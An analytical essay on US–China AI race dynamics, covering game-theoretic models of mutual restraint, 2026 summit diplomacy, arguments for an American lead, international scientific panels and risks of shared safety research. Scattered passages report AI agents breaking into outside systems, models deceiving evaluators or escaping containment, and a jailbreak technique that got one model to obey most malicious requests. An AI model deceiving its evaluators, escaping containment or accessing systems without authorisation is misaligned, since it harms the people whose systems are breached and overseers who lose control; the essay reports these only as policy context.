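The numerical example for the middle range uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The first three values put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then pace itself too, slowing down is more profitable. If the rival would keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The leader therefore races, even though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

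Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g. If g is one half, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of development at full speed. If the danger of racing is low, pacing fails however short the delay. If the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in revealing internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators.

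This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information can be dangerous, but the two cases differ in what a competitor can do with the information. A follower that makes a single choice it can't reverse may learn that it is close enough to win by cutting corners, whereas competitors that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to reward restraint and respond to a breach. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, also studies information, in races where competitors have unequal capabilities and are uncertain about them when they decide how much to invest in safety.

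Whether a competitor can restart after stopping may also matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can pause and resume at any time, but in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, a firm that stops cannot start again. A government would presumably risk less by agreeing to a pause it could end if the other side cheated.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model firms that care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace themselves, and the same should hold for governments that care about their citizens' lives. But in their model a lead raises profits and never lets one side eliminate the other, so the model leaves out the decisive breakout that makes restraint between states hardest. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same speed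 whatever the firms do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) represents the benefit of coming first as a "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (the winner takes all). Each country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model treats subordination to a rival and loss of control over AI as separate dangers, so the second can outweigh the benefit of winning. The paper argues that self-interest could therefore lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But this conclusion depends on governments believing the risk estimate. A government that would stop if it believed the risk was 15% might race if it believed the risk was 1%.

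Models of AI races also differ in who bears the danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety precautions save money and progress faster, but only they bear the risk. This assumption fits a company whose own product might fail. Loss of control over a very capable system would endanger careful competitors too, so they would have less reason to be careful alone and more reason to seek an agreement.

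Laboratory evidence suggests that people can race without wanting to dominate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to the player's own risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind can all lead to unsafe choices, in addition to a player's own appetite for risk. As in the 2019 model, the risk fell only on the player who took it. The volunteers' choices are also a weak guide to the behavior of governments, which have intelligence services and years to deliberate.

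### Do race models fit AI?

All these models involve a few competitors and a lead worth having. One might object that AI spreads too easily for either condition to hold. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. China's short lag behind American systems also suggests that leads soon disappear.

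If leads are short-lived, a breakout is less likely to be decisive, so the payoff from cheating (T) falls and restraint between the two leaders is easier to sustain. But the diffusion that shortens leads also brings in competitors outside the agreement. Even if neither cheated the other, the United States and China could abandon the limit because a third country, or a company beyond their control, was catching up. A two-player model omits this problem, and any solution would have to include controls on chips and trained models.

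A lead of a few months may also matter more in the future than it does now. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the leader could pull away before its rival had copied its last advance. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and Rendall and colleagues note Fearon's argument that a rival could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But governments may race before the question is settled because, as Jervis observes, decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. The models can therefore apply even when both sides are wrong about what they would gain by winning.

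### The functions that restraint requires

Together, these arguments imply five functions, which somebody has to perform even if no organization does:

1. **Agree a limit.** Both sides need the same understanding of what the limit covers, which is a coordination problem, and they have to settle how much each gives up, which is a bargaining problem.
2. **Give assurance.** A state that is complying needs some way to prove it, because a partner that prefers joint restraint may still advance out of fear.
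3. **Detect breaches.** Each side has to discover cheating early enough to respond within its response window. A smaller gain from each breach allows more time.
4. **Make a response credible.** The cheater has to expect an answer that would leave it worse off. A threat to resume an all-out race is hard to believe if the race would be just as dangerous for the state making the threat, so the two sides may need smaller responses that they have prepared in advance.
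5. **Revise the terms.** A compute cap loosens as algorithms improve, and the balance between the two countries may shift. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner that sincerely wants restraint today may not want it later.

If both governments are in an assurance game, good evidence of compliance may be enough, with little need to threaten punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence helps only if someone acts on it.

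## Whether Washington and Beijing want mutual restraint

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI was on the agenda each time. They are not known to have agreed to any limit on how fast or how far either country may advance AI. One explanation is deadlock, in which at least one government prefers an open race to joint restraint. Another is that both would accept restraint on the right terms, but neither wants to ask first.

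### Public positions

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump posted that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He presumably meant the rules, since Mint reports that a few weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down. He has also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA.

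Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with Beijing, said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (quoted in Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). An official who ranks the dangers that way might accept a considerable risk of an accident to avoid coming second. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

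After returning from Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China, and reports that he gave no details. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would probably reject a limit on frontier training for that reason.

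China's government has not said that it wants to slow down, but it hasn't ruled it out. On September 14, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about proposals for a slowdown and about Amodei's warning that American security would suffer if China got ahead. The spokesman answered that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, takes this as a reply to Amodei's framing and not as a position on any particular way of pacing AI. That seems right, since the question combined a slowdown with an accusation. Still, the spokesman did not take the opportunity to say that China would slow down if the United States did.

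At the White House in September, Xi said that the United States and China had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In Shenzhen he told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither remark commits China to a particular pace of AI development. A government that promises human control could still race, or it could decide that keeping control requires going slower.

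Chinese regulators have been more specific about the dangers. Zhao points to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee, which lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a developer that kept a powerful system in-house might escape many of them.

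The two governments also disagree about where to discuss AI. On September 28, a foreign reporter told Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, that the new arrangement with Washington looked closer to the narrow American approach than to China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Washington's dislike of global governance would rule out a restraint body run by the United Nations, but not necessarily a bargain between two governments.

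### Agreements up to November 2026

The two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump's second term. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which China had never stated before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House put this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports.

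At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent announced plans for a protocol on best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models. He told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

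The September summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical and describe talks about AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

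According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue belongs to the two countries' trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had already held a first session. This arrangement may matter more than the vocabulary. It puts AI before senior officials who meet often and can exchange concessions across subjects, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

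Neither government has defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. To report such an event, a government would first need to require its own companies to tell it about serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

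On November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent remotely. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury was therefore helping to tighten chip controls on China while leading the AI talks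 with it, three days before the presidents met.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement included the understanding. But Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), so the leaders could put a shared position in writing when they wanted to. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

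| Measure | What the governments announced | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | No, it limits one use |
| Protocol on best practices, planned in May 2026 | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | No, it is aimed at third parties |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | No |
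| Incident channel, September 2026 | Alert each other to serious incidents | No |
| Exchange of testing practices, expected from November 2026 | Compare how each side tests models before release | No, though tests could delay some releases |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | No, it limits one use |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | No details published by late November | Unknown |

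Bessent said that the military understanding, which would require a human in major operations, had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested to a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reports. Only the joint guardrails could restrict development, but Trump's talk of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" makes that unlikely.

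### The case for an American lead

If a US lead is safer than parity, the United States has a reason to refuse any deal that would let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case at length. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends, but those motives don't determine whether its arguments are sound.

Anthropic's political argument is that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or fail, but AI could take over their work. The company's military argument is that a government that gains a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones might use it within weeks. Anthropic cites as an example its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit chains of software vulnerabilities.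 If a Chinese developer had built such a system first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

A lead might also make AI safer. When two developers are closely matched, each has reason to release systems before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and measures to stop the copying of American models could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they were ahead. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

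Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Bessent's remark in Beijing implies the same. McGuire gives this view some support, since he thinks cooperation is harder while China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that whoever has a lead will use it carefully. A lead allows the leader to be cautious, but the leader still has to slow down, and Bessent wants American developers to "continue at the frontier" as the best defense against Chinese models. Anthropic itself rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a government can always find a reason to preserve its lead instead of slowing down.

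A lead in AI doesn't protect a country from accidents. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an American company at the frontier, and VOA reports that Australia later alleged that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The next such incident could just as easily hit China. Americans are also exposed to Chinese systems, because Chinese developers often publish their models in full, and Anthropic notes that users can then remove the safeguards. If a very capable system escaped human control, it could harm people in either country, regardless of which was ahead.

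Anthropic's point about neck-and-neck races also supports mutual restraint. If rivalry makes developers careless, a limit that both sides trusted would ease the pressure without either having to win first. The argument for a US lead is therefore strongest against a deal that the United States couldn't verify or that gave China parity for nothing in return, and much weaker against a verified limit that preserved part of that lead.

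### China's fear of permanent second place

Chinese leaders have reason to suspect that a slowdown would make the American lead permanent. Amodei's plan, for instance, combines pacing with measures to protect that lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a plan by its effect on competition as well as safety. Xi had already objected to American technology controls at his last meeting with Biden in 2024, saying that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave.

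The Chinese debate has grown more suspicious since. After Reuters revealed plans for an AI dialogue in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more American controls regardless, and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They will have seen the November chip rule as confirmation that more controls were coming.

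A simple freeze looks worse for China than for the United States. An analysis cited by Anthropic estimates that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If both countries stopped training frontier systems for two years but kept building data centers, the United States would resume with better models and an even larger advantage in chips. An equal slowdown could also lengthen China's lag. If China is eight months behind and both countries halve their speed, China will need 16 months to reach the current American level.

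A ceiling that lets both sides advance only to a fixed level would instead favor the country that is behind, which could keep advancing until it reached that level while the leader waited. China would therefore have less to fear from a ceiling than the United States, which would lose its lead. Each government can truthfully say that some form of restraint would be unfair to it, even if another would suit it well.

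China may stay in second place even if it keeps racing. If Anthropic's figures are right, the gap in chips will widen without an agreement, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A deal that gave China access to more chips or a right to catch up to a common ceiling could leave it better off than an open race would. But Beijing may not believe the figures, and it may not trust Washington to keep such a deal under the next president. It also has less to lose from waiting if it expects its own chip industry to improve.

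China is as exposed to AI accidents as the United States is, and Chinese regulators evidently take the risk seriously. On September 1, China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass the closed environments built to contain them. If Chinese leaders come to see an American accident as a threat to China, they would have a reason to want American developers to slow down, but they could get that only by offering something in return.

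### Deadlock, or nobody willing to ask first?

Whether a government wants joint restraint depends largely on the terms. Suppose the United States would accept any limit that left it at least six months ahead, while China would accept any that left it no more than four months behind. No deal would satisfy both, and they would appear deadlocked. If a serious accident then frightened the United States into accepting a three-month lead and China into accepting a five-month lag, any American lead between three and five months would satisfy both. A deal would have become possible because the two governments saw more danger, even though their values had not changed.

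Observers can therefore infer little about what a government wants from its public refusal to slow down. A government in deadlock would refuse, and one in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse until it had an enforceable deal. In an assurance game, a government might still refuse because it doubts that the other side will follow. A government that wanted a deal would also have reasons to keep quiet, because asking first could make it look weak at home and encourage the other side to hold out for better terms.

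The strength of a refusal as evidence of deadlock depends on how much more often a government in deadlock would refuse than one that privately wants restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first would refuse publicly 95% of the time and the second 80%. An observer who started with even odds should then think deadlock only 54% likely after hearing a public refusal. If both governments instead received a serious private offer, with inspections and acceptable terms, they might refuse it 95% and 20% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of deadlock from 50% to about 83%, so it would be far more informative than a public refusal.

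Friendly statements are equally weak evidence. Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control, nor did Trump by announcing guardrails without content. Officials can also say one thing in public and another in a meeting. On the day of the September summit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them publicly. His change of tone by November could equally mean that he was always more flexible than he sounded or that he had found a kind of guardrail that places no burden on American companies.

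Neither government is united. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, and Trump acknowledged both views, according to KJZZ. Given such different advice, Trump may not have decided how he ranks the outcomes.

Actions are better evidence if a government would find them costly under one explanation and worthwhile under another. The November chip rule doesn't meet that standard. The United States might tighten controls because it wants to win outright, or because it wants something to bargain with. An offer to relax the controls in exchange for a verified limit would be hard to explain if Washington simply preferred to race. Reactions to the other side's moves would be more revealing still:

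| If the rival... | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for restraint in a speech | Refuses | Refuses, or agrees and cheats | Probably waits for proof |
| Slows down first and proves it | Keeps advancing | Keeps advancing, unless it expects the rival to resume | Slows down too |
| Offers a limit with inspections and penalties, on acceptable terms | Refuses or stalls | Accepts | Accepts |

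The table is based on the assumption that the government in question is itself in "deadlock". If only the other side prefers to race, a willing government may make offers for years without result. Stalling is also hard to recognize at first, because a government in deadlock may agree to talks to look responsible or to slow its rival. It should become easier to spot when the rival concedes the points that were supposedly blocking agreement and the talks still make no progress.

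Smaller steps could provide some evidence sooner. Either government could pay for research on verification, let the other side's experts visit one of its data centers, or give its regulators the power to halt a training run. A government that promptly used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident by one of its own companies would put itself at some disadvantage by giving its rival sensitive information. That would make its later assurances more believable, though a government that only wanted a safer race might do the same.

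By these standards, the United States looks closer to deadlock than China does, at least over broad limits on development. Trump and his officials have repeatedly rejected such limits, tightened chip controls and pressed for more data centers. But a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also do all of this while it had no deal. There is less evidence about China, which has neither proposed a limit nor rejected one that left it room to catch up. As far as the public record shows, neither government has had to respond to a concrete offer from the other. The next opportunity to make one is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

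## What scientific consensus, joint safety research and shared benefits can do about racing

The Commission on Frontier AI, the AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative could not offer restraint on behalf of the United States or China, but they might affect how each government would respond to an offer from the other. A scientific report could change what officials believe about the danger, joint research could reduce the danger, and shared technology could reduce the disadvantage of coming second. In the 2023 table, the entries for geopolitical risk are "No" for consensus building and safety research and "Maybe" for access.

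### Agreed science and the temptation to advance alone

If governments race partly because they underestimate the danger, better evidence could make them more careful. Ho and colleagues hoped that agreement among experts would create "a shared desire" for measures against the risks. They wanted experts to agree early, because some dangers may require international action before they materialize.

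A numerical example shows how beliefs about danger can change the game. Suppose that any advance, by one state or by both, has a probability p of causing a disaster, which is worth 0 to each state. Joint restraint avoids the disaster and is worth 60. The payoffs are invented, but their ranking of the outcomes is plausible.

| Outcome for one state | Expected value | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
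| It advances alone | 100(1 − p) | 80 | 50 |
| Both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50(1 − p) | 40 | 25 |
| It restrains itself alone | 10(1 − p) | 8 | 5 |

When the risk p is 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 40 instead of 8 if the rival advances. When p is 0.5, advancing against a restrained rival brings only 50, less than the 60 from joint restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game. The change happens at p = 0.4, where the payoff from advancing alone, 100(1 − p), equals 60. A commission that persuaded both governments that the risk was 50% rather than 20% would therefore remove the temptation to advance alone, and it would need no inspectors or penalties to do so.

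Racing would still be an equilibrium, however. A state that expects its rival to advance gets 25 by racing and 5 by holding back, so it races, and the rival reasons in the same way. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. At p = 0.5, a state should restrain itself only if

60q + 5(1 − q) ≥ 50q + 25(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least two thirds. For any p above 0.4, the required confidence is 2(1 − p)/(3p). It falls to one sixth when p is 0.8, so more alarming evidence makes it easier to take a chance on the other side. But a state that restrains itself alone faces the same disaster as everyone else and comes second as well, so it always needs some confidence that its rival will hold back.

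This result depends on the assumption that a race is no more dangerous than an advance by one state. If a race carried a 90% risk and an advance by one state carried a 45% risk, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, since holding back while the rival advanced would be worth 5.5 and racing would be worth 5. Evidence that competition itself causes accidents could therefore do more to encourage restraint than evidence that AI is dangerous in general.

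Science can also help while states are still tempted to cheat. In repeated play, restraint lasts only if each state gives the next period a weight of at least (T − C)/(T − R). With the payoffs above, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers that weight from 0.5 to about 0.29. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a less patient government will now keep to a limit.

Both governments have to accept the evidence. If China thinks p is 0.5 and the United States thinks it is 0.2, the United States would advance regardless of what China did, and China, knowing this, would race too. A secret Chinese assessment would achieve nothing, however accurate. The best argument for an international commission over separate national ones is that if both governments publicly accept the same findings, each learns something about what the other believes.

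A commission could also make racing more attractive. If its experts concluded that p was 0.1, the value of advancing alone would rise to 90. Ho and colleagues want the Commission to study opportunities as well as risks, and a report might convince both governments that AI is more valuable than they had thought. If advancing alone were worth 130(1 − p) instead of 100(1 − p), it would bring 65 even at p = 0.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Honest research won't necessarily favor restraint, though that isn't a reason to hide the findings.

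Knowing the danger may not be enough to prevent racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* concludes that competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk, so people may take the risk even when they do not underestimate it.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The closest counterpart to the Commission is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. According to Minkara, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, and their terms run until February 2029. They write an annual report synthesizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to the United Nations, they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments or employers.

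The United States opposed the panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, Newsday reported. China did not oppose the panel, and experts from both countries sit on it. American scientists can therefore contribute to its findings, but those findings can change the US government's behavior only if the government accepts them, and it has already rejected the panel.

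The UN's AI panel works faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which it resembles. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel's yearly reports with the IPCC's cycles of six to seven years. The IPCC is slowed by governments reviewing its drafts and approving its summaries. The UN panel is more independent of governments, largely because richer countries resisted any channel for official influence. This makes its findings more scientifically credible, but governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved line by line, and the panel lacks that advantage.

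Its independence from industry is less certain. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding them would remove people who know the systems well, but their membership gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss findings they dislike.

The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and plans a fuller one for 2027. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that AI was not slowing down, that power over it was becoming more concentrated, and that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This rule protects the panel's reputation, but it also tends to exclude the estimates that would matter most for restraint. A government that accepts that "control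 is not guaranteed" could still put the risk of disaster at either 20% or 50%, and in the example above the lower figure produces a prisoner's dilemma and the higher one an assurance game.

The UN scientific panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Better measurement might provide that evidence sooner, but the panel found that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

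A second counterpart, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, leads the report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. The United States and China were among the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026.

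In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) expected these reports to inform regular AI summits, which would coordinate testing by national institutes and give governments an occasion to act on the scientists' findings. The UN panel has a similar forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Mila, Bengio's research institute, the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Every UN member can attend, but the Dialogue does not negotiate limits on the United States and China.

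One precedent in the 2023 paper, the Scientific Assessment Panel on the ozone layer, is more closely tied to government action. It reports to the members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When the science changed, those governments already had a procedure for tightening the limits. A scientific commission on AI would likewise be more useful if it reported to a body that could tighten limits on AI, but governments would have to create that body first.

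The panel's reports still give officials who already favor restraint something to cite, and they may matter a great deal after a serious accident, when governments look for an explanation that doesn't come from their rival. But unless Washington becomes more willing to listen to the panel, national bodies such as CAISI are more likely to change the US estimate of the danger.

### Safer methods may encourage bolder use

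The Safety Project could reduce the danger without changing anyone's mind about it. If its researchers found a reliable way to stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers, both countries could use it. Each advance would then be less likely to end in an accident, even if the two countries kept racing.

But they might respond by taking risks they had previously avoided. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each period. In every period it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it reaches the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning,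 but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e is again enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster. The more a state minds losing, the more reason it has to deploy early.

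In one of the paper's numerical examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. Each state has a 25% chance of gaining a level in each period. The weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. Suppose first that the most powerful version has a 25% risk. That risk is enough to deter both states. They wait at the start and use only the weaker version if the follower catches up. The model's equations then give about a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster.

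If safety researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 15%, both states find it worth using immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16%. Even if they reduced the risk to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than when the technology was too dangerous to use. Stafford and his co-authors call this effect risk compensation.

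Something similar could happen with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their safeguards proved inadequate, and better safeguards would presumably have let them resume sooner. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers had held back for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to field such weapons while they were still quite dangerous.

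Risk compensation is less of a problem between bitter enemies. If two states hate losing so much that they already deploy the most powerful AI system they have, safer methods cannot make them any bolder, and the overall danger falls. This is a fairly good defense of a US–China Safety Project, because it means that shared safety research is less likely to backfire the more intense the rivalry already is. In the model, lower enmity never increases the overall danger, so a project that also built trust would have a second way to help.

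The model assumes that knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so it shows how safer technology affects decisions to deploy but not decisions to spend more on research. It also assumes that, for each side, a disaster is worse than losing the race, which some officials might dispute.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests a more hopeful effect. In its model, firms can pace themselves by slowing down to match the progress of safety research. They cannot sustain pacing if the effective hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research. This cutoff was 0.5 in the earlier example. If a Safety Project raised g from 1/2 to 3/4 and left the hazard unchanged, the cutoff would fall to 0.25. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.4 could then sustain pacing instead of racing, because each would give up less speed by waiting. They would also advance faster than firms could by pacing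 themselves before the project, when the safe speed was lower.

The two models differ in what the competitors do with better safety research. The research can increase the danger if they use it to justify a deployment they had avoided, but it reduces what they give up by waiting if they agree to wait for it. Joint research is therefore more promising as one of the terms of a pause than as a substitute for a pause.

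Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can make powerful technology much safer, rather than slightly safer. Alternatively, they could concentrate on a less powerful version, so that states have a reason to choose it. Both strategies are hard to follow. Researchers may not know in advance how much a method will help, and it is difficult to justify withholding one that could prevent an accident today.

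### Access to a rival's models

The best AI systems for the Safety Project to study belong to companies that may not want to share them. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers with access could copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how its developers trained it. This is a commercial problem among American companies, but it is also a security problem between the United States and China, since better access for safety researchers could shorten the American lead.

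In a joint project, the United States would have to provide most of the new access to models. Chinese developers often publish their weights, so American researchers can already study many of the best Chinese systems without asking. That is partly how the British and American institutes could test Kimi K3. The leading American developers keep their weights private, and American officials and companies are trying to stop Chinese developers from copying American models.

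The 2023 paper proposes several ways to reduce the risk. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous capabilities through the interface that ordinary customers use. Research on a model's inner workings requires access to its weights, but may not require the latest model. The project could also divide up sensitive information and review results before release. Restricting membership would help too, but excluding China would defeat the project's purpose of reducing racing between the two countries.

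The rivals could also share safety methods without sharing their models. During the Cold War, the United States fitted some nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. In 1962, a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The United States could share the idea without opening its warheads to Soviet engineers. Similarly, in the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November 2026, each government would apply what it learned to systems in its own country.

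Sharing safety methods has two drawbacks. Without some form of inspection, neither country could tell whether the other used them. And many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents, but it also gives the country that is behind a better agent.

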